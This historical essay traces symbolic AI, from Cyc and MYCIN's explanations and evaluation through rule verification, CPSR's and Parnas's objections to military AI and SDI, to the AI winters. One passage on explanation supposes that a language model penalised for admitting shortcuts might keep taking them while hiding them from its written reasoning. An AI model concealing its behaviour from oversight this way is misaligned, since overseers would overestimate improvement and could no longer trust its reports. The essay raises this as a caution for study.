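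Haigh gives far larger figures, writing that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, which housed Cyc for its first ten years. These figures almost certainly describe the whole consortium. MCC had just over 400 employees, and the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) puts its budget at about $55 million a year, or $550 million over ten years. Four hundred researchers would also have put in Liu's 2,000 person-years in five years. The project moved to a new company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. According to Wood's *The Cost of Common Sense*, Cycorp consisted of Lenat and 54 employees when it was ten years old.

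### Judging a closed project

Cycorp stayed in business by selling services to government agencies and companies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a medical system meant to find patients for studies when a doctor typed a request in English. Another system, for banks, flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

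A programmer could have given an ordinary expert system that rule in a few minutes. Cyc's advantage, if it had one, was that nobody had to foresee the need for the rule. Lenat offered some evidence of this in 2019, when he said that a project for the Cleveland Clinic had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If that is right, Cyc was using knowledge entered for one purpose to serve another, which had rarely been possible with expert systems. But some of Cycorp's former employees suspected that specialised programs would have worked as well for many customers. They also recalled writing special code by hand to get answers that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles.

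Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Cycorp never released the full system, withdrew the free version in 2017, and took most of its technical documentation off the web at about the time it turned to commercial work. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who both favour symbolic methods, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Liu's account is openly hostile and relies on anonymous recollections for much of what it reports about events inside the company. It is more reliable on the missed predictions, because Lenat made them in public.

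Cycorp presented Cyc as an alternative to machine learning. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), it objected that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results. Lenat and Marcus were more conciliatory in a paper published shortly before Lenat's death in 2023. They argued that language models were fluent but untrustworthy, and that a system like Cyc could supply explicit facts and reasoning that people can check. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus does not expect Cyc to replace language models, but holds that researchers still have to achieve its goal of getting machines to represent common sense and reason with it.

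The 2023 paper also reverses part of the original plan. Lenat had argued that a program needs hand-written common sense before it can understand English. He and Marcus now hoped that neural networks would translate English into CycL, so that Cyc could finally learn by reading. Liu observes that a network that can do this well must already have much of the common sense that Lenat thought it could not acquire. This objection defeats the case for building the foundation by hand, though there is still a case for adding a system that people can check.

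### Brittleness in trained models

Language models rarely make the kind of mistake in the measles story. They can work out that a Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots is rusty, and they can tell who feared violence in the sentence about the protestors. They learned this from text, which Lenat had thought impossible without a foundation built by hand. Writers rarely state that dead people stay dead, but in millions of texts people stop doing things once they have died, and a network trained to predict the next word can learn that pattern. In 1985 nobody had enough digital text or computing power to test this.

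A trained model still needs upkeep because its training data ends at a certain date. Developers have to retrain it or give it a way to retrieve newer information, but they no longer have to find and edit thousands of separate rules.

The failure to recognise limits, which McCarthy had described in 1983, has been harder to fix. In results OpenAI published in September 2025, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions on a test of short factual questions and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, though it answered slightly fewer correctly (22% against 24%). OpenAI's researchers blamed the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better if it always guesses. The difference suggests that training can greatly reduce this part of brittleness,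 but the newer model still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Trained models can also fail in a way that expert systems did not. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that a reasoning model was more than twice as likely to get a mathematics problem wrong when they added a remark about how much cats sleep. An expert system would have ignored the remark, because none of its rules mentioned cats. The researchers had searched for phrases that would mislead the models, so their result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Newer models have also overtaken the ones they tested.

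## Explaining, verifying and validating expert systems

A brittle program gives no warning when a case lies outside its rules, so users needed some other reason to trust an expert system's advice. From the mid-1970s on, researchers tried to provide one in four ways, which the dog licence program can illustrate:

- A trace lists the rules and facts that the program used. Ann needs a licence because Rex is a dog and Ann owns Rex.
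- A justification gives the reason for a rule, such as that the town uses the fees to deal with stray dogs.
- Verification checks the program against its specification, for instance by looking for two rules that charge the same owner different fees.
- Validation checks how well the program does the real job, for instance by comparing its decisions about a hundred residents with an experienced official's.

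### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN could show a trace during a consultation. The doctor could type WHY instead of answering one of its questions, and could then type HOW to ask about any fact in the reply.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and prints rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, because the organism has a certain reaction to a dye, is rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes that the organism probably belongs to a family of gut bacteria, with a certainty of 0.8. A second WHY displays the next goal, identifying the organism, and the rule that needs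 its category. The doctor then asks HOW MYCIN knows about the dye and the oxygen. It replies "You said so" for the dye and cites rule 027 for the oxygen.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it stored its goals in a tree, with a record of the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down to answer HOW. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate into English the same rules that its inference engine was using.

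A trace can expose a brittle failure. If the program that diagnosed a car with measles had listed its evidence, the user would have seen that it had treated rust as a rash. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) gave this as one reason for building explanations into expert systems. But a trace helps only if the user knows enough to spot the mistake, and the doctors who most need advice about an infection may not.

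### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He found that the rules left out much of what a student needs to know. Clancey (1983), *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule but not the reason, which was enough to prescribe correctly in ordinary cases. But a doctor who knows that the rule protects the teeth can decide to break it when a child has an infection that could be fatal without tetracycline.

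The rules also hid their authors' strategy. One of them links alcoholism to two kinds of bacteria in meningitis patients over 17. The age condition serves only to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but MYCIN stored it in the same form as the medical conditions. Whether the program asked about alcohol before steroids depended on the order in which the rules were entered, so a student could learn nothing about diagnosis from the order of the questions. Clancey and a colleague reorganised the rules in a new system, NEOMYCIN, in which general strategies, such as considering the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones, were kept separate. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the parts of each rule were for.

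Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct. An explanation can also be convincing but false. For example, medical students remembered that bacterial meningitis lowers the sugar in the spinal fluid by thinking of the bacteria as eating it. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but low sugar was still a good sign of the disease. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, concluded that a justification helps people interpret and improve a rule but does not prove it correct.

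William Swartout at MIT wanted to keep the reasons behind a program's steps from the start. He worked on a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in too large a dose. When a user asked why the program had asked for the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. The reply accurately traced what the program was doing but gave no medical reason for it. Swartout pointed out that people can likewise bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

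Swartout's own system, XPLAIN, wrote the program for calculating doses itself, from two kinds of knowledge that people had entered:

- Causal facts: for example, low potassium can lead to a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat, and so can too much digitalis.
- General principles: for example, if a patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as the drug, reduce the dose.

XPLAIN looked for facts that fitted the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote the steps for reducing the dose in each case. It also recorded how it derived those steps. If a user asked why it needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis increase the same risk. The justification therefore matched the program, though both would be wrong if one of the causal facts was wrong. People still had to state the principles, and MYCIN's doctors had found that kind of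 knowledge hard to put into words.

Swartout contrasted both kinds of explanation with text that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. Somebody can change the program without updating the text, so the two may not match. The written reasoning of today's language models has a similar weakness. MYCIN's trace listed the rules that had produced its conclusions, whereas a model's reasoning is text the network generates before answering. This text often influences the answer, but it may leave out other influences. For example, if developers penalised a model for writing that it was taking a shortcut, it might keep taking shortcuts and learn only to stop mentioning them. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would then overestimate the improvement.

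### Checking the rules against each other

Rules that look reasonable individually may still not fit together. The Stanford group ran into this problem with ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that searched ONCOCIN's rules for the first four faults in the table. CHECK, a program for expert systems built at Lockheed, also looked for circular rules, according to *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*.

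| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply to the same case but give different results | One rule charges dog owners £10 and another charges them £15 |
| Redundancy | Two rules apply to the same case and give the same result | Two rules charge dog owners the same £10 |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions | One rule charges all dog owners £10, and another charges dog owners over 65 £10 |
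| Missing rule | No rule covers a case that needs an answer | There are fees for one dog and for two dogs, but none for three |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its start | Ann needs a licence if she owes the fee, and owes the fee if she needs a licence |

ONCOCIN's checker grouped all the rules that determined the same quantity in the same treatment, and made a table of every combination of their conditions for each group. One table covered the dose of the cancer drug cytoxan, which depended on whether the patient's blood counts were high enough for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Each condition was either true or false, so the table had eight combinations.

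The checker found that rules 600 and 69 conflicted in one of the eight cases, a later cycle in which the patient had low blood counts and had recently had radiation. Rule 600 repeated the previous dose, up to a limit of 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Rule 69 did the same but reduced the dose for the low blood counts. If the previous dose was 200 milligrams and the reduction was a quarter, rule 600 would give 200 and rule 69 would give 150. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that fitted, so the dose would have depended on which rule it tried first.

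The same table contained a redundant pair of rules and two combinations with no rule. For a missing rule, the checker could print a draft that left the dose blank for the cancer specialist to fill in. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa et al., 1982) reported that the checker found rules the specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts, most of which arose because somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment.

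A person still had to review the results, because some apparent faults are harmless. A missing rule may be for an impossible case, such as a pregnant man. MYCIN had some deliberately circular rules, which it tried only after all the others. Redundant rules did little harm in ONCOCIN, but they would have made MYCIN count the same evidence twice. Two copies of a rule with a certainty of 0.6 would have given a combined certainty of 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84.

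Passing these checks does not show that the rules are true, because the checker compares rules only with each other, not with patient cases. If the specialist had entered every dose at twice the correct amount, the table would have had no gaps or conflicts. The checker also could not determine whether rule 600 or rule 69 was wrong. Tests on real cases can catch such errors, but Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of tests can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base has no mistakes.

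### The 1979 evaluation of MYCIN

The Stanford group validated MYCIN by comparing its advice with that of doctors. The results of an early test on blood infections were encouraging but hard to interpret because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a stricter test on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before they know which organism is causing it.

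A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN prescribed drugs for each case, as did five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a doctor training in infectious diseases, a hospital resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions judged the results. For each case, they first wrote their own prescription, then rated the ten others as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The ten prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

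| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Doctor training in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
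| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The judges disagreed with each other as well as with MYCIN, which helps explain how the program could do as well as specialists with a score of only 65%. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, and a different choice of ten cases could easily have reversed it. The study is good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, but not that it chose them better. The doctors who had treated the patients also did well, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

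Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN, whether it would help patients, what it would cost and what legal problems it would raise. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show how MYCIN would handle a case outside its rules. The program also worked from detailed written summaries, whereas a doctor at a terminal might misunderstand a question. When Swartout had people try the digitalis program, one of them did not know whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable". A wrong answer to such a question can produce bad advice even if all the rules are right.

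Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that MYCIN would need further tests of its reliability and effectiveness before routine use in a clinic. The 1979 evaluation provided some of the evidence, but MYCIN never left the research setting. The usual explanations are practical. MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection and ran on a large shared computer that few hospitals could afford. Doctors could spend half an hour typing answers to dozens of questions, even though much of the information was already in the patient's chart. It was also unclear who would be liable if the advice harmed a patient. A better knowledge base could have widened MYCIN's coverage, but it would not have removed the other obstacles.

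## Computer professionals' objections to military AI

In 1983 DARPA began to fund expert systems that would advise pilots and admirals in battle. MYCIN's designers could compare its advice with that of specialists before any patient depended on it, but such a comparison is much harder to make for advice given in battle. A group of computer scientists objected that commanders would rely on these programs in unforeseen situations, where expert systems were weakest. Their dispute with DARPA overlapped with a larger one about President Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles.

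### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The plan for the programme, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million over five years. It promised three demonstrations:

- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could scout up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate", a group of expert systems that would watch over the aircraft, diagnose faults, suggest tactics and understand spoken commands.
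- For the Navy, a battle management system that would forecast the enemy's moves, propose responses to the commander of a carrier group and simulate their results.

The demonstrations accounted for only $48 million of the $295 million planned for the first three years. Most of the rest was for chips, computers and general AI software. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, put the demonstrations at the centre of the plan because he doubted that Congress would pay for a "technology base" alone.

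Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the programme assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. DARPA's estimates for the land vehicle reflect this assumption. Its navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and perform 7,000 rule applications a second, whereas existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and performed 50 to 100 applications a second. Its vision system would need to run at least 250 times as fast as the most powerful conventional computers. DARPA got these figures by scaling up from laboratory experiments, and so risked the first-step fallacy.

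DARPA knew that scaling up could bring surprises, and chose realistic demonstrations partly to find them. But a year before Lenat started Cyc, it also wrote that methods for mechanising common sense "have solidified".

### The case made by CPSR

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981. Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020) describes a debate among CPSR's members over whether to call military computing immoral or to explain what computers could not do. In its early years CPSR mostly explained what computers could not do, a subject on which its members could speak as experts.

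Some researchers also chose their jobs to avoid military work. Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in Reagan's missile shield, according to Communications of the ACM.

Three CPSR members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote an assessment of DARPA's plan, which Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They did not oppose military projects as such, and they accepted that AI was an important technology. They objected to automating critical decisions, for these reasons:

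1. Battle is unpredictable. DARPA agreed, and gave this as a reason for the programme: fighting had become too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers.
2. Any computer system, with or without AI, responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations. Outside that range it would need common sense, which draws on background knowledge that nobody can list in advance. People who give a friend directions to their house don't explain what to do about fallen trees or flat tyres.
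3. An unforeseen event can therefore set off a wrong reaction, and people have to catch it.
4. Faster weapons leave people less time to do so. For defence against nuclear missiles, DARPA itself expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

The second step is the brittleness that McCarthy had described in 1983. Ornstein and his co-authors could support the third with real cases in which American missile warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for possible attacks.

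The most serious false alerts came in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because test data for a simulated attack had got into the live system. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a failing chip put false missile counts into warning messages, and bomber crews started their engines. Each time, officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert.

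Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, examined these failures in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He concluded that nobody could be confident such systems would work properly in a crisis, and he argued against any policy of launching missiles on a computer's warning alone. He also worried that officers who dismissed a false alert in calm times might believe the same alert during a confrontation.

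The alerts are strong evidence for the third and fourth steps of CPSR's argument, because they show that ordinary faults could send false alerts to commanders and that people with a few minutes and a second source of information could catch the errors. AI played no part in the alerts, so they are not evidence about AI.

### DARPA's answer

DARPA had already replied to much of this in its plan. It argued that conventional software was failing in battle because it was inflexible, and gave the example of a radar for tracking aircraft. The enemy had the same radar, and began sending planes in groups of four that split up as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction and get it to the front.

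An expert system could explain its reasoning and stored its knowledge as separate rules, so DARPA expected people to adapt it much faster. The plan also left decisions to people in two of the demonstrations. The Navy's system would propose options for the commander to choose from, and the pilot's associate would take over routine chores.

This is a good answer when fighting lasts for weeks and people have time to check the machine's advice. But programmers can add a rule for a surprise only after it has happened, and XCON's programmers had found that a new rule could stop an old one from applying. The answer is weakest for missile defence, where the first battle might be the only one and DARPA itself saw little room for human decisions.

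The article in Computers and People quotes a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984, at which Senator Joseph Biden asked Cooper about a mistake by the President that might provoke a Soviet attack. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

### What the demonstrations delivered

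The land vehicle had the most publicity and the worst results. On its first public run, in May 1985, it followed about a kilometre of paved road near Denver at a slow walking pace (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The rules allowed it to drive up to a quarter of the way without using its vision system.

Shadows, dirt on the road and the glare of the low autumn sun caused errors in the vehicle's vision system. One program for following the road assumed flat ground. Another could handle hills but not curves. A third could handle both but was too slow for the computers on board. Faster hardware would have helped with the third program, as DARPA had assumed, but it would not have enabled the vehicle to distinguish shadows from other dark edges.

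DARPA had received some warning. Clinton Kelly, who managed the project, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". In 1984 Ronald Ohlander, who oversaw DARPA's vision research, told a conference that the people heading the government's AI efforts were "pretty level-headed" (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, *The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). He later called the project "a real stretch". DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987, though related work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

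The pilot's associate got further. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. Its expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and it could not reliably recognise some manoeuvres. It never went into service. Two of the Air Force officers in charge, quoted by Good Science Project, wrote in 1991 that methods for verifying and validating such systems were still lacking.

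Battle management was the clear success. At Pearl Harbor, developers tested their programs in a room near the fleet's headquarters, using the same data headquarters received. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some tasks that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy put part of it into regular use.

These results fit CPSR's argument fairly well. The Navy's system received its information as data, and officers had time to check its output, whereas the other two systems had to interpret roads or enemy manoeuvres within seconds. But none of the three faced an enemy during the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how they would have coped with deliberate surprises.

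By 1993 the programme had cost about $1 billion. Its end was part of the AI winter of those years. DARPA never formally declared the programme a failure, but it moved its computing research towards fast numerical calculation.

### Parnas and "Star Wars"

Reagan had announced the missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983. Critics called it "Star Wars". It was separate from DARPA's programme and far more expensive. Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

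David Parnas, an expert on software engineering, joined a panel that advised on this software. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988). He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to defence work in general. On 28 June 1985 he resigned and submitted eight short essays. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas argues that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system.

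He began by explaining how software differs from other engineering products. If a bridge holds lorries of 20 and 30 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold one of 25, because its behaviour changes continuously with the load. Software has separate states, and a tiny change in the input can make a program take a completely different path. Tests of some cases are therefore weak evidence about the cases in between, and there are too many cases to test them all. A program with just 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying each one would take more than 36 years.

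Mathematical proof can cover every case, but the proofs Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks. Proof tools have become much more powerful since then, but his other objection still holds. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a specification for SDI that they had reason to trust, because it would depend on Soviet weapons and decoys that might change on the day of the attack.

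Parnas wrote that, in practice, software becomes reliable through use. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. SDI's software would have to work the first time, in a war lasting about an hour, on a network that the enemy was destroying. Nobody could stage a realistic rehearsal with thousands of missiles.

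Parnas did not expect AI to help SDI in either of two senses of the term. The first was getting computers to solve problems that had needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each program relied on a careful study of its own problem and offered no general method that SDI could use. The second was building programs from experts' rules of thumb, which he considered dangerous. Builders added a rule whenever they found a case that the old ones did not cover, so "one never knows when the program will fail." SDI also had no experts to interview, because nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

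His one example of an expert system in real use was XCON, which he had seen described as a "maintenance nightmare". He believed a well-designed conventional program could replace it. DEC's experience supports the complaint about maintenance, but its failed attempts at a conventional program count against his belief that one could replace XCON.

### Could a looser design tolerate errors?

Others on the panel disagreed with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reports the complaint that he had judged a concept before anyone had fully developed it. In its December 1985 report, the panel accepted that a tightly centralised system would be too complex. It recommended many battle stations that worked largely on their own and exchanged little information. Engineers could then test one station and infer how the whole system would behave, and the defence could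 survive the failure of some of its parts. On this view the software did not have to be perfect, because a defence that stopped most missiles might still deter an attack.

This is a serious answer to the demand for error-free software, but it depends on the stations failing independently. If each of 100 stations has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, about ten will fail, and the chance of losing more than twenty is below one in a thousand. If a mistake in their shared software causes the failures, there is a 10% chance of losing all 100 at once. Parnas had made this point in his essays. He had seen software survive partial failures only when the failures were independent, unlikely and predictable from experience, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

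Supporters of SDI often cited the telephone network as a large, reliable system with many separate parts. In January 1990 AT&T's long-distance exchanges disrupted one another for about nine hours because of a mistake in the software they shared. Engineers could at least repair that network while it was in use. As Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, SDI was never built, so no battle tested either side's prediction.

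### Objections to AI and objections to software

Most of Parnas's case would apply to a missile defence that used no AI, because its software would still have too many states to test, an uncertain specification and no realistic trial. CPSR acknowledged that its point about unforeseen situations also applies beyond AI.

Two of Parnas's objections concern symbolic AI in particular: rules built up by trial and error have no clear standard of correctness, and knowledge engineering needs experts who can already do the job. CPSR added that, although few officials would let an ordinary program replace a commander's judgement, a program advertised as having common sense might tempt them to. Cooper's reply to Biden suggests that this worry was reasonable.

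The objection about common sense is much weaker now, because language models can easily work out what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. The objection about testing remains strong, because a trained network also has far more possible inputs than anybody can try, and its developers have no complete specification to check it against.

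## The second AI winter and rival explanations of AI winters

By August 1984, some AI researchers were using the phrase "AI winter" for a possible future collapse of their field. The name came from nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war. That month the AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its conference in Austin, Texas. Expert systems were attracting heavy investment, and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was a year old. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing the worst that could happen within five years, though he did not think this collapse, or even a milder version of it, was very likely.

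Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried about big companies than about the press. Schlumberger, Xerox, Texas Instruments and others had set up AI groups, but there were far too few trained people to staff them. According to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Schank said that many of the members had simply "read an AI book". He expected the groups to disappoint their companies, whose presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials. Schank had overpromised too. Ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that his goals were too hard, he had replied that he could reach them in ten years, but he did not.

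Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but thought that government funding would continue and probably grow. When asked about the speech programme that DARPA had ended in the 1970s, he said that he had not been there at the time but had heard that the agency dropped it in favour of newer projects and kept most of its other AI work. He put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

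John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and adjust their expectations. When an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he named several, but he had only hearsay about how much companies used the ones outside DEC.

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
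|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll | DARPA gave up its land vehicle in 1987 and let the programme fade away, but the Navy used some of the results |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project fails, and the government immediately gets out of computing | Few people wanted the machines, but the project ran for its planned ten years |
| Every start-up fails | Many did, but the four best-known sellers of expert system shells still existed in some form in 1999 |
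| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines in 1991; DEC was still maintaining its expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but universities kept their AI courses and professors |
| Everybody renames their research projects | Many people did |

McDermott predicted the direction of events correctly, but he was wrong wherever he said "every", "all" or "anything". Haigh therefore goes too far when he writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described". Ohlander was right about the shakeout but wrong about DARPA, which began cutting its AI research within a few years.

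### The collapse of the market

The market for Lisp machines was about $200 million in 1986, according to Phillips, and Symbolics had 58% of it. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

Lisp programmers were less productive on ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun, but these machines cost about half as much and were improving quickly. If a special processor runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months, they will catch up in three years unless the special one improves too. A company has to recover the cost of each new design from the machines it sells, and Symbolics built only one or two thousand of its main model, while Sun had many more customers.

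Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics had signed ten-year office leases in 1986 because it expected to grow, then had trouble finding tenants for the space it didn't need. It went bankrupt in January 1993. By 1999 its software ran in emulation on a general-purpose DEC processor about as fast as it ever had on Symbolics's own chips.

The shell vendors had a different problem, because most customers needed help to turn a shell into a working expert system. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half of its revenue from services and only a quarter from software. Services were harder to expand, since a company has to hire more consultants to sell more consulting but can copy a program for almost nothing. Competitors also undercut the vendors' prices. IntelliCorp's shell cost $60,000 and Teknowledge's simpler one $12,000, but by 1988 another company was selling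 a basic shell for $99.

Teknowledge lost $10 million that year on revenue of $14 million, and merged with a company that sold computer systems to manufacturers. IntelliCorp made its last profit in 1989. The Carnegie Group had not made a profit by then, but recovered under a new president. Inference relied on consulting until it found a market in software for call centres. Forecasts made in 1986 had put the AI market in 1990 at between $2 billion and $12 billion. Phillips puts the actual revenue at around $400 million, but warns that such totals are rough.

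The decline among researchers was slower and lasted longer. In another column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

### Business rules, decision support and machine learning

At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said that his four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". Such renaming became common in the 1990s. Companies sold rule-based programs under the names "business rules" or "business logic", and researchers, according to Senator, wrote proposals about "decision support" or "optimization".

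Some of this was disguise, but some reflected a real change in the product. Oracle, for example, built rule processing into its database software, and customers who wanted that feature had no reason to think of it as AI.

People who worked on neural networks usually called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, because AI had a bad name and symbolic researchers dominated its professional associations. This habit continued after the winter ended. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to help choose the papers, but few were interested.

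Because of the renaming, the length of the winter depends partly on which labels are counted. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) compared sixteen illustrations of AI's history from papers, blogs and presentations. The illustrations generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentions the Semantic Web, a plan to publish facts online in a form that programs could reason about. Research on the Semantic Web boomed from 2000 to 2010 and drew on logic and knowledge representation, two central subjects of symbolic AI, although the standard classification of computer science lists it under information systems. The boom suggests that research on these subjects continued during the supposed winter, but it does not show that money or confidence had returned to projects labelled AI.

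### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

An AI winter can be a fall in research grants, private investment, membership of AI societies, publications or mentions in print, and these need not fall together. After the 1980s boom, most of them fell together, at least in the United States and Britain. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books were less than a third as frequent as at their peak.

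The evidence for an AI winter in the 1970s is mixed. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no first AI winter, and that the idea owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Its membership rose from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's survey appeared, to 3,500 in mid-1978, an increase of about 23% a year and faster than in the previous four years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of artificial intelligence in print also rose steadily through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

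These figures rule out a general loss of interest, but they are weak evidence about funding, since a researcher could lose a grant and still belong to SIGART. Computer science was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART's growth may therefore show mainly that AI kept its share of a growing subject.

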